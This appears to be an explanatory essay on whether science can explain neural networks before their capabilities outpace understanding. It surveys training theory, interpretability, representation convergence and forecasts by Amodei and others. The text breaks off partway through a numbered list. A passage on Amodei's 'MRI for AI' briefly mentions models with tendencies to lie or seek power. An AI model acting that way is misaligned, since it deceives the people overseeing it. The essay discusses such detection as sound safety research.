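# Can Science Explain Advanced AI, or Will Capabilities Outrun Understanding?

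## What it would mean to explain an AI system

ChatGPT, Claude and most other leading AI systems run on neural networks, very large mathematical functions that get their abilities from training on data. Programmers write the training procedure, which produces the behaviour. The companies that make these systems can therefore measure what they do much better than they can explain how they do it. Researchers disagree about the future of this explanatory gap between what an AI system can do and what anyone can explain or predict about how it does it. Some expect science to close the gap well enough for people to predict and govern advanced AI. Others expect capabilities to grow faster than understanding, so that the most powerful systems go into use before anyone can explain them.

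### How training works

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons because they loosely resemble nerve cells. Numbers enter at the first layer, each neuron combines the numbers it receives and passes on a result, and the last layer gives the answer. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes a typical image network in which the first layers respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The network learns these patterns during training, without a programmer choosing them.

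Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients of training. There is an architecture (how the units connect), a set of data, a task (a score for the network's performance on the data) and a learning rule (a formula that changes the weights). The score is the loss, a number that training drives down. In its simplest form the learning rule is

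new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

The gradient has one entry for each weight, which measures how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

For example, a network could have a single weight, w, and multiply its input by w. Its training data contain one example, in which the input is 2 and the correct output is 6. The loss is the square of the error, and w starts at 1. The network outputs 2, so the error is 4 and the loss is 16. The gradient is −16, and with a learning rate of 0.05 the weight increases by 0.8, to 1.8. The output is then 3.6 and the loss is 5.76. Another step raises w to 2.28 and reduces the loss to about 2.07. After enough steps, w is very close to 3, so the network multiplies its input by about three, although nobody wrote that instruction.

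A language model goes through the same process with billions of weights or more. Its loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer.

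Training reduces a network's error in small steps, so it could get stuck at a point where every small step makes the error worse. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) offers a physicist's explanation of why this rarely happens while the error is still high. A network with a billion weights can change in a billion directions, and at least one of them almost always reduces the error. That intuition may account for much of the success of training, but it applies to nearly any large network and does not explain what a particular one has learned.

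### Why seeing every number is not enough

A single weight is easy to interpret when it is the only one, since w = 3 means "multiply by three". In a large model, hardly any single weight has a meaning of that kind. Its makers can print every weight, change any of them and record every intermediate number while the model works on an answer. Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity. They suggest trying to write a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats using only pixel values. People invented deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) because they could not write such formulas, so it should be no great surprise that the formulas that training finds are hard to read.

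Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said of his company's work in a 2023 talk quoted by VentureBeat that "what we build is a process which builds the thing." Nguyen (2026) writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that neural networks are structurally transparent but that their inner workings elude understanding.

The phrase "black box" conflates two claims that Henry (2026) separates in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*. The first, that nobody can look inside a model, is true only for outsiders who send text to a company's servers and get text back. The second, that nobody fully understands what is inside, is true for the makers too. Henry compares this to the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does.

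### Prediction, explanation, control and guarantee

*Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a column for the news site Axios, reported in September 2026 that leading developers "can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it". Both claims may be true while it remains doubtful that the lack of understanding causes the lack of control. Predicting, explaining, controlling and guaranteeing a system's behaviour are separate achievements. A bank that uses a small neural network to read handwritten digits on cheques could achieve any one of them without the others.

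Suppose a clerk compares a year of the network's readings with the correct amounts and finds that it misreads one in fifty 7s as a 1. She can predict next month's errors fairly well, but she doesn't know why they happen, can't change them, and can't guarantee that the network will read the next cheque correctly.

Now suppose that nobody has counted the errors, but an engineer looks inside the network and finds a group of units that respond to the short bar some people draw through a seven. When he switches these units off, the network starts to confuse barred sevens with ones too. He can now explain that the network confuses unbarred sevens with ones because it relies on the bar to tell the two digits apart. He still cannot forecast the number of errors, because that depends on how the customers write. He also cannot correct the errors if the supplier has fixed the weights in a chip, and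 there may be other errors with other causes.

A manager who knows none of this can require a clerk to approve every reading before money moves. That gives the bank control over the consequences of wrong readings, although a tired clerk will miss some and nobody can say which readings will be wrong or why.

A guarantee is a proof that holds without exception within its stated terms. For example, a mathematician might prove that changing the brightness of one particular scanned cheque by less than one per cent cannot alter the network's reading of it. The proof does not show whether the reading is correct, why the network gives it, or how the network will read the next cheque. Nguyen counts such proofs among the existing uses of formal verification, but finds them hard to scale to modern networks and mostly limited to cases where somebody can state exactly what "correct" means.

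Older sciences show the same separations. Nguyen notes that medicine gets reliable outcomes from mechanisms that doctors only partly understand, while biologists can explain heredity and natural selection but still find living systems hard to predict or control. In brain research, *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025), which describes a contest to predict brain activity in people watching films, treats prediction and explanation as related goals, neither of which implies the other. It argues that prediction helps explanation because an adequate explanation should predict successfully, and because ranking models by accuracy suggests which of their properties matter. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) adds that a model that reliably predicts a system can also be used to control it, whether or not anyone can interpret the model.

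An explanation helps people reason about conditions that nobody has yet observed. Suppose a new school syllabus teaches everyone to write sevens without the bar. The clerk's figure of one in fifty would no longer be reliable, because it came from the old handwriting, but the engineer could use the explanation to predict that errors will rise. People put AI systems to new uses every week, so this ability to reason about new conditions is probably the strongest reason to want an explanation of them.

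### Three levels of explanation

A request to explain an AI system is ambiguous because the system can be explained in several ways. Simon and colleagues distinguish three levels of study and compare them to physics, biology and psychology.

| Level | What researchers study | Comparable science | An answer to "why does it misread sevens?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training dynamics | How data, architecture and learning rule shape the weights | Physics | Few sevens in the training data lacked a bar, so learning to recognise them did little to lower the loss |
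| Internal mechanisms | Which parts and steps inside the trained network produce an output | Biology | Certain units respond to the bar, and the output depends on them |
| Overall behaviour | What the system can do, what it tends to do and what goals it seems to pursue | Psychology | It takes sevens without a bar for ones, and more often when the writing is hurried |

Simon and colleagues want the physics to become a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. The biology is mechanistic interpretability, which explains a trained network by finding the internal parts and steps that produce its behaviour. They note a rough match with the three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for any system that processes information: the physical implementation, the procedure, and what the system computes. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) also draws on Marr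 to defend the behavioural level. It argues that changing the wording of a question and recording the effect is a causal experiment, just as changing the activity inside the network is.

All three answers about the sevens can be true at once, and a bank might need any of them. The levels are harder to separate in large models. Nguyen observes that it is often unclear whether a behaviour comes from individual neurons, interactions between layers, the training process or the data, whereas scientists in a mature field usually know at which scale to look. People also explain each other's behaviour through beliefs and desires without knowing anything about neurons, but Nguyen doubts that such explanations carry over readily to artificial systems.

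*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns researchers against assuming that a behaviour is organised at the level where their method happened to give results. Researchers need to test which level is right in each case. In the prefrontal cortex, experimenters could still read off what task an animal was doing after they had excluded every neuron that responded selectively to it, so the information lay in the population of neurons. In artificial networks, however, other researchers have found single units with a clear meaning, and manipulating those units changed the behaviour.

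### Whether an explanation can exist, and whether it will come in time

Doubts about explaining AI come in two kinds. In-principle doubts are about whether an explanation can exist at all, and in-time doubts are about whether it will arrive before people need it. Nguyen raises an in-principle doubt, that a network may carry out a computation so complex and spread out that no description of it is short enough for a human to grasp. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) finds that current methods explain only narrow subsets of capabilities, prompts or neurons. Because this finding describes the progress of a young field, it is evidence about when an explanation might arrive, but hardly any evidence about whether one is possible.

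| | It comes in time | It comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| **A full explanation can exist** | People understand advanced AI before they have to rely on it | Understanding arrives after the most powerful systems are in use |
| **No full explanation can exist** | Partial accounts turn out to be good enough | Powerful systems stay unexplained, and partial accounts fall short or come late |

The lower left cell makes sense if people need only a partial explanation, since that could arrive even if a full one is impossible. Nguyen raises the possibility of new standards that relax the demand for interpretability.

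Many people who seem to disagree belong together in the top row. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argued that neural networks follow a more readable logic than his colleagues had thought. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). If right, Hilton's figure is a serious objection to any claim that the work is nearly done, but not to the claim that someone could do it. Ganguli is confident that physics can supply the mathematics for understanding neural networks, but is also alarmed, and sees a "fierce urgency" to get it.

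### Where the dispute came from

Statisticians disagreed about how to study black boxes before modern chatbots existed. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) described two cultures in his profession. He pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs into outputs, which people study both to predict future outputs and to learn how the box connects them to the inputs. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians assumed a simple formula for the inside of the box and drew conclusions from the fitted formula. The other 2% treated the inside as unknown and looked for any procedure that predicted well on new data. Breiman objected that the majority's conclusions described their own formula, and described nature only if the formula was a good copy of it.

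Breiman's evidence came from problems such as recognising letters. A decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, is easy to follow, but it got 12.4% of one set of letters wrong. A "forest" of many such trees that vote on the answer got only 3.4% wrong, but nobody can follow the combined vote. He gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, and advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand why. He also trained one small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions. They were about equally accurate, but each gave a different picture of how the inputs mattered, so an accurate model may not reveal the true mechanism.

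Judea Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, recalled that when Breiman's essay appeared, he read it as contrasting models that describe data with causal models, which represent the process that generates the data. Breiman treated nature as the black box and the neural network as a tool. People now want to understand the network itself, which has become a black box too.

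Sixteen years after Breiman's essay, Ali Rahimi of Google attacked the field's habits in a speech accepting a prize at the main yearly conference on neural networks, then known as NIPS. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he told the audience, as Synced (2017) reported. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook and a pioneer of neural networks, called the charge insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineering has almost always come before theory, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also complained that researchers had once dropped neural networks for more than ten years because no theorem guaranteed that training would converge, although in practice it did. He compared preferring methods merely because theory covers them to searching for lost keys under the street light when you dropped them somewhere else.

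Rahimi and LeCun were closer than their exchange suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi granted that alchemical methods are useful and said the problem was not a lack of mathematics. He wanted simple experiments and theorems, so that newcomers could learn from small building blocks instead of whole models. Hutson (2018), in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, distinguished Rahimi's complaint about the field's rigour from the black-box problem of explaining why a given system gave a given answer. Rahimi still has a case about the field as a whole. Even Simon and colleagues, who are optimists, describe the training and use of large models in 2026 as "more alchemy than science".

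### The two views and the questions between them

The explanation view is that science will explain advanced AI well enough, and soon enough, to predict and control it. This explanation need not account for every weight, just as a theory of gases need not give the path of every molecule. The outrunning view is that AI capabilities will stay ahead of scientific understanding when it matters most. Someone can hold this view and still admire existing theory and expect a complete theory eventually.

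They part on five questions:

1. Can researchers predict the results of training before they pay for it?
2. Can they explain the inside of a trained model, in enough detail and with enough confidence to rely on the explanation?
3. Can they foresee a model's behaviour in situations unlike those of its training and testing?
4. Can AI systems do the explaining themselves, so that understanding speeds up along with capabilities?
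5. Does control depend on explanation in the first place, or could people manage powerful systems safely without it, as the bank manager manages the cheque reader?

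## The case that science will explain AI

Simon and thirteen colleagues make the most detailed case that science will explain AI, in a paper published in April 2026 and revised in November. They argue that a theory called learning mechanics is already taking shape. It would describe the training process, a network's internal activity, its final weights and its performance, and make numerical predictions that experiments could refute.

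Their optimism starts from the claim that deep learning is hard to understand because it is complex, not because its workings are hidden. Physicists had to infer the laws of motion from imperfect observations of planets and falling bodies. In deep learning, people wrote the laws themselves, and experimenters can rerun the training with one thing changed. The essay *thoughts on learning mechanics*, which a researcher in this area posted on the forum LessWrong, even argues that we already know the fundamental laws of deep learning and only have to understand their large-scale consequences.

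Those consequences could still be very hard to work out. Physicists have had the equations of fluid flow since the nineteenth century but cannot calculate the path of turbulent water far ahead. But Simon and colleagues cite fluids in support of their view. An engineer can combine the width of a pipe and the speed, density and viscosity of the fluid into one number, the Reynolds number, and use it to predict whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent. That is often all the engineer needs, and Simon and colleagues hope for similar results about training.

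### A network simple enough to solve

Some of their evidence comes from networks that can be analyzed exactly with mathematics. The best known is the deep linear network, whose units only multiply by weights and add. (Units in ordinary networks also apply a nonlinear step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.) A linear network with two layers of weights can compute only what a single layer can, but it learns differently. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out the whole course of its learning in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

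Suppose the training data describe a hen, a cock, a female salmon and a male salmon. The network receives two inputs, the kind of animal (+1 for a bird, −1 for a fish) and its sex (+1 for female, −1 for male). It must output ten properties, each as +1 for yes or −1 for no. Nine, such as feathers, wings and gills, depend on the kind of animal. The tenth, whether the animal lays eggs, depends on its sex. In this example, the strength of a pattern, s, is the square root of the number of properties it determines, so kind has a strength of 3 and sex has a strength of 1.

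Suppose also that each pattern has its own unit in the middle of the network. Let a be the weight into that unit and b the combined size of the weights out of it. The product ab measures how much of the pattern the network has learned, and learning is complete when ab equals s. If the loss is half the square of the remaining error, the learning rule becomes

new a = a + η × b × (s − ab)

new b = b + η × a × (s − ab)

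The change in each weight depends on the size of the other, so small weights grow slowly at first and then faster, like money at compound interest. Let every a and b start at 0.1, with a learning rate η of 0.1. In the first step the weights for kind grow by 0.1 × 0.1 × (3 − 0.01), which is about 0.03, or 30%. The weights for sex grow by 0.1 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.01), which is about 0.01, or 10%. Repeating the calculation gives these values of ab:

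| Steps | Kind of animal (target 3) | Sex (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.31 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 2.92 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 3.00 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 3.00 | 0.97 |

After 15 steps, the network has learned 97% of the difference between birds and fish but only 15% of the difference between the sexes. The second pattern is weaker, and the network needs 40 steps to learn 97% of it.

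The formula that Saxe and colleagues derived gives these times without any stepping. If u₀ is the starting value of ab, the network has learned half of a pattern after

t = ln((s − u₀) / u₀) / (2ηs)

steps. That comes to 9.5 steps for kind and 23.0 for sex. In the stepwise calculation the halfway points fall just after steps 10 and 23, because the formula assumes infinitely small steps. Apart from the logarithm, which changes slowly, the learning time is inversely proportional to the strength of the pattern.

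The network learns one pattern before the other because it has two layers. With one layer, each weight would cover a tenth of its remaining distance at every step, however strong the pattern, so the network would learn both at the same pace.

Strong patterns in real data are often broad regularities, while many weak ones are accidents of the sample. A network that learns strong patterns first may therefore learn the regularities before the accidents, which is one hypothesis about why trained networks do well on new data. Saxe and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network on 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 features that followed a branching tree. Its learning curves were reasonably close to the formula, though they warned that the match probably depends on the problem. More than a decade later, researchers have solved several special nonlinear cases, but Simon and colleagues concede that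 no unified framework covers them.

### Infinite networks and regular behaviour

Large systems are sometimes easier to describe than small ones. Physicists derive the ideal gas law by assuming infinitely many particles, and it describes real gases well. Theorists likewise study networks with infinitely many neurons in each layer, where they can describe the neurons as a group without tracking each one.

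This work showed that networks can learn in two ways, which theorists call lazy and rich. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 30, learning was lazy, and the loss fell although the weights barely moved. When they multiplied it by 0.1, learning was rich, and the neurons' weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three target neurons. The multiplier therefore determined whether the network changed its internal features or left them almost unchanged. Many theorists also assume that any practical network roughly approximates an infinite one. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and admit that nobody has made it precise or proved it.

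Other evidence comes from regularities that researchers measured before they tried to explain them. Scaling laws, which relate the loss to model size, data and computing power, are the most famous. A stranger example involves the sharpness of the loss, which is how strongly it curves in its most curved direction. When researchers train a network on all its data at every step, the sharpness usually climbs to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays there.

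The one-weight network that learned to multiply by three shows why 2/η matters. Its loss had a curvature of 8, which equals 2/η when the learning rate η is 0.25. At any lower rate, the weight settles at 3. At a rate of 0.3, the first step would carry it from 1 to 5.8, and every later step would overshoot by more. When the sharpness of a large network passes 2/η, the overshooting pushes the weights towards a flatter region and the sharpness falls back, which keeps training from failing in the same way. Theorists have derived this effect, and their predictions of the weights' path closely match experiments, but they have no quantitative explanation of why the sharpness of realistic networks climbs to begin with.

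Theory has also helped developers choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. The study of infinitely wide networks led to a method for tuning these settings on a small model and reusing them on a large one. The company Imbue, in its summary of the paper by Simon and colleagues, reports that developers now use this method to train production-scale language models.

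### Do different models learn the same things?

A theory of one network would be much more useful if other networks were similar, and there is some evidence that they are. Two image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the boldest claim of this kind. A representation is the list of numbers that stands for an input inside a model. The paper argues that as vision models and language models grow, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even though one kind learns from pictures and the other from text. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

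Their test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others whose representations in a vision model were closest to it. They did the same for its caption in a language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test and got a score of 0.135, or 1.35 matches in ten, compared with about 0.1 matches by chance. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million pictures instead, the score fell to 0.008. In the larger collection, the nearest neighbour of a car picture in the vision model might show another car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbour of its caption in the language model might describe a car of the same make. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, kept their agreement in larger collections. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision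 and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score higher on measures of similarity even when their representations are unrelated. Wider layers inflate some scores by chance, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. The researchers corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of pictures and captions to find the score expected by chance. After the correction, most of the convergence in measures of overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, recovered part of the overall convergence by measuring how items relate to each other separately from the exact distances between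 them. After a similar correction, the models still converged on these relations, both nearby and across the whole collection, but much less on exact distances.

Some of the similarity may have little to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. On one common measure of similarity, the trained models scored 0.612 and untrained models with random weights scored 0.864. Shared architecture can therefore make models look alike before they have learned anything. The trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input, and they diverged in the later stages where they reasoned about it.

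*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) provides the best recent evidence for convergence. For each word, the researchers found the internal direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, roughly aligned one model's directions with another's. They then took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to one region of an image inside a model that handles both pictures and text. The second model reported a different object only in that region. This is an easier test than using a purely visual model, because the second model had also learned from text. Still, the intervention shows that models can share structure that affects their output, which similarity scores alone cannot establish.

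Together, these results give theorists good reason to look for laws that cover many models. They do not support the claim that all models share a single representation, and an explanation of one model's finer details may not hold for another.

### What learning mechanics would leave out

Learning mechanics aims to predict coarse averages. For the bank's cheque reader, it might predict how fast the error rate falls as the training data grow, or that rare ways of writing a seven will be the last thing the network learns. It would not find the units that respond to the bar through the seven. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory will be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own, and leave the study of particular mechanisms to mechanistic interpretability.

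Simon and colleagues expect interpretability research and the theory of training to help each other. Interpretability researchers often assume that features correspond to directions in a network's activity, or that a circuit occupies only a small part of the network. A theory of training could show when those assumptions hold and explain why a network's mechanisms form at all. They compare the theory's role to that of evolution in biology.

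This narrow scope makes the theory easier to achieve but less useful for governing AI. A theory can predict average behaviour accurately and still miss rare behaviour that does great harm. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it might do, and learning mechanics would help with that mostly by improving other methods.

### Why an explanation should exist at all

The physicist David Deutsch offers a much more general argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people are "universal explainers", able to explain anything in nature that has an explanation. He draws on the theory of computation, in which a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. People can follow any such program with the help of tools. Deutsch therefore thinks that another mind could have more speed and memory than ours, but could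 not understand anything forever closed to us. He equates the belief that part of the world lies beyond explanation with belief in the supernatural.

Deutsch thinks we can explain a system without following all its parts. He discusses an example from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which a huge network of dominoes tests whether 641 is a prime number. One domino would fall only if 641 had a divisor other than 1 and itself, and it stays up. An observer could record every domino that falls and still miss the best explanation of why that one stands, which is that 641 is prime. Someone who prints out all the weights of a neural network is in a similar position, and on Deutsch's view should look for a higher-level explanation.

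This is a good reply to anyone who thinks neural networks are uniquely mysterious. It is less convincing against Nguyen's worry that a network's computation may have no description short enough for a human to grasp. The dominoes have a short explanation because somebody designed them to test for primes, whereas training might produce behaviour that depends on thousands of unrelated details. Tools could help people store and search those details, but people probably still would not understand the behaviour in the ordinary sense.

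Even if Deutsch is right, his argument supports only the claim that science can explain AI in principle. He doesn't say when it will. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he argues that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery in detail would mean having already made it. This counts equally against confident forecasts that understanding will come too late and forecasts that it will come in time. He also counts any entity that can create explanations as a person, so another AI might be the one that eventually explains AI.

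### Objections to the theory

Researchers have sought a theory of deep learning for decades without success. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026) traces much of the later pessimism to a 2016 paper by Zhang and colleagues, which showed that ordinary networks could learn random labels for their training data. Classical theory explained a model's success on new data by limits on what it could fit, but a network that can memorise random labels has no useful limit of that kind. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that experiments are now cheap and informative, and that many more people work on the problem. They add that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. Their reply shows that past failure is weak evidence against an eventual theory. But the comparison with other sciences also weakens the claim that a theory will arrive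 in time for people who need it before relying on advanced AI.

Another objection is that theorists only understand systems that are primitive compared with a modern language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a full account of language models will take considerable time, but hope for "local theories" of parts of the process in the meantime. They cite hyperparameter scaling and better learning rules as signs that such theories already help.

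The sharpest challenge to that claim came from LawrenceC (2026), a LessWrong author who published *Quick Paper Review* soon after the paper's release in April 2026. LawrenceC found the case that there will be some theory stronger than the case that it will be useful or broad. The main complaint was that the theory had mostly explained facts people already knew. Hyperparameter scaling was the notable exception, but even there engineers could have found the rules by experiment or from a simple model. The deep learning engineers LawrenceC had talked to said that academic theory had not helped them with language models, which is hard to reconcile with Imbue's report that production-scale training relies on one of its results. LawrenceC also objected that learning mechanics does not try to identify the algorithm inside a particular network, and so would fall short of the paper's title even if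 it succeeded.

A few days later LawrenceC partly retracted this criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. LawrenceC had seen the hyperparameter method as the work of one brilliant individual, Greg Yang, but after more reading realised that it grew out of earlier work at Google Brain on how signals travel through very wide networks. At least one tradition in the field had therefore made cumulative progress and produced predictions that held up in practice. LawrenceC still considered the strong claim "far from established", since establishing it would require explaining why training generalises, why particular architectures work and which features a network learns.

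Both the retraction and the remaining reservation seem right. One well-confirmed tradition is enough to refute the idea that deep learning theory cannot work. But that tradition concerns how to train networks well, and a developer can do that without knowing what a network has learned.

Some critics say we need a theory of data more than a theory of learning. In the comments on LawrenceC's review, one reader argued that sophisticated theories of training are so hard to connect to the best language models because the important complexity lies in the data. LawrenceC answered that the learner matters too, since a rock cannot generalise from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues say both theories are necessary. They are surely right, but *thoughts on learning mechanics* reports that its author has not yet found a satisfying theory of data.

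Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have made a promising start. They wanted to predict how fast the loss falls as a model gets more training text. Their argument has three steps:

1. The statistical link between two pieces of text weakens with the distance n between them, in proportion to n^−β. A model trained on P pieces of text can detect only links stronger than the random noise in its sample, which is proportional to 1/√P. The longest usable distance therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)).
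2. The more preceding text a model can use, the less uncertain the next piece becomes. The avoidable part of that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to n^−γ.
3. If the model quickly learns to use all the text within its reach, the avoidable part of its loss shrinks as P^(−γ/(2β)).

For a collection of simple children's stories, the measured values were 0.325 for γ and 0.88 for β, which give an exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much text should therefore reduce the avoidable loss by about 35%. For Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141, which predicts a reduction of about 28% for the same increase in text. Both predictions agreed well with the learning curves of small language models.

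The result is impressive because nobody fitted the exponent to the curve it predicts. But the prediction was not made entirely in advance, since Cagnetta and colleagues had to train models to estimate γ. Their tests also covered context lengths of only a few tens of pieces of text, whereas leading models handle more than 100,000. The statistics of language also cannot be the full explanation. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained models to predict random walks, which are sequences made by moving at random around a network of points. The loss followed the same type of curve about as closely as it does for natural language.

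The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people do, which would make human theory pointless. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs are more likely to come from human experts working with AI than from AI alone, and that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can read. LawrenceC found this the weakest of their replies, largely because of doubts about how useful the theory is today. Simon and colleagues also do little to defend their forecast about human experts. Their point about oversight is better. It explains why people would want a readable theory, but gives no reason to expect one in time.

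### What the explanation view predicts

The view commits its holders to results that other people can check:

- **Scaling exponents before measurement.** Theorists will calculate how fast the loss falls from properties of the data, architecture and learning rule, and publish the figure before anyone measures it on a large model. *thoughts on learning mechanics* considers this a telling test because one number has to combine all three ingredients. If every new kind of data or model still needs a fresh fit, the prediction fails.
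- **The order of learning.** Given a set of data, a theory will state which patterns an ordinary nonlinear network learns first and roughly when, as Saxe and colleagues did for linear networks.
- **Settings by calculation.** Developers will compute more of their hyperparameters and search for fewer of them by trial and error.
- **Finite networks as approximations.** Making a network larger will bring it closer to the behaviour of an infinite one. A benefit that comes only from being small, and that nobody could get in any other way, would refute this.
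- **Convergence under a fixed test.** Better models will agree more closely on a measure of similarity that researchers choose in advance and correct for chance. Results so far favour this for relations between items and count against it for fine detail.
- **A definition of features.** Theorists will define mathematically what a feature is, and the definition will predict where the methods of mechanistic interpretability work and where they break down.
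- **A date.** Simon and colleagues list ten open problems, including several of those above, that they expect learning mechanics to be able to solve in the next decade. If most of them remain open in 2036, the in-time claim will have lost much of its support, even if the in-principle claim survives.

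## The case that capabilities will outrun understanding

People who expect AI capabilities to outrun understanding usually rely on two arguments. The in-time argument is that developers can make AI more capable without understanding it, while the research needed to explain it is slow and the systems keep changing. The in-principle argument builds on Nguyen's worry that a system may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. More researchers or a later release date would help with the first problem, but neither would produce a short explanation if none exists.

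### Capability without theory

The best-known account of progress without theory is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use a great deal of computation had beaten methods that relied on human knowledge of the problem. Researchers usually planned as if they would always have the same amount of computing power, but its price kept falling exponentially, so methods that improved with more computation overtook the rest.

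The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About 20 years later, the same happened in Go, with programs that used search and learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Each time, building in human knowledge helped at first, but progress later levelled off, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search or learning.

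This history is good evidence that developers don't need to wait for a theory, but it doesn't show that the resulting systems are hard to explain. The chess program, Deep Blue, got its strength from search, yet Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI could kill everyone, use it as their example of an AI that people fully understand. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that its engineers could have given the entire meaning of every number in the program. Learned systems are harder to explain because training fills a network with contents that nobody chose. Sutton recommends building systems through learning. He calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and advises researchers to build in only the methods that can discover them.

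Theory still contributes somewhat to capability. Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep the idea of convolution (looking for the same small pattern everywhere in an image), and developers already use theory to choose hyperparameters. But this kind of theory could widen the gap between capability and understanding, because it makes models more capable without showing what they have learned.

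### Amodei's forecasts

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He wanted an "MRI for AI" that would probably find a wide range of problems in a model, such as a tendency to lie or to seek power. He would "bet strongly" on having one within five to ten years, but he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

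Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, it had found at most about 3% of them. It had traced a small number of circuits by hand but expected a model to contain millions. Interpretability has improved since then, but models have also become larger and more complicated.

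The two forecasts are hard to compare because 2026 and 2027 are the earliest dates for very powerful AI, while the bet on the scan gives a range of deadlines from 2030 to 2035. If the powerful systems arrive in 2027 and the scan arrives within that range, people will rely on them without it for three to eight years. The scan could also come first if AI progress is slower than in the earliest forecast or research is faster than in the bet. Anthropic's own goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, which would be at roughly the same time as the earliest arrival of very powerful AI.

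Amodei does not consider the outcome fixed. Every advance in interpretability makes faults easier to find, and he hoped that the United States and other democracies could use a lead of one or two years over China to let the research catch up. Such a pause would be long enough if interpretability were a year or two behind, but not if it were three or more years behind.

### Explicable, but built first

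Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic than Amodei about timing, but they reject the in-principle argument. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, they give four reasons to think that people can understand intelligence:

1. People have a poor record of calling things inexplicable. Many scientists once believed that chemistry and physics could never account for life.
2. Intelligence shows regularities. The same kind of brain that evolved to make hand axes can also design nuclear reactors, so it must use something more general than a separate trick for each task.
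3. Human thought has structure that science has not yet described. Your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal model of the brain can.
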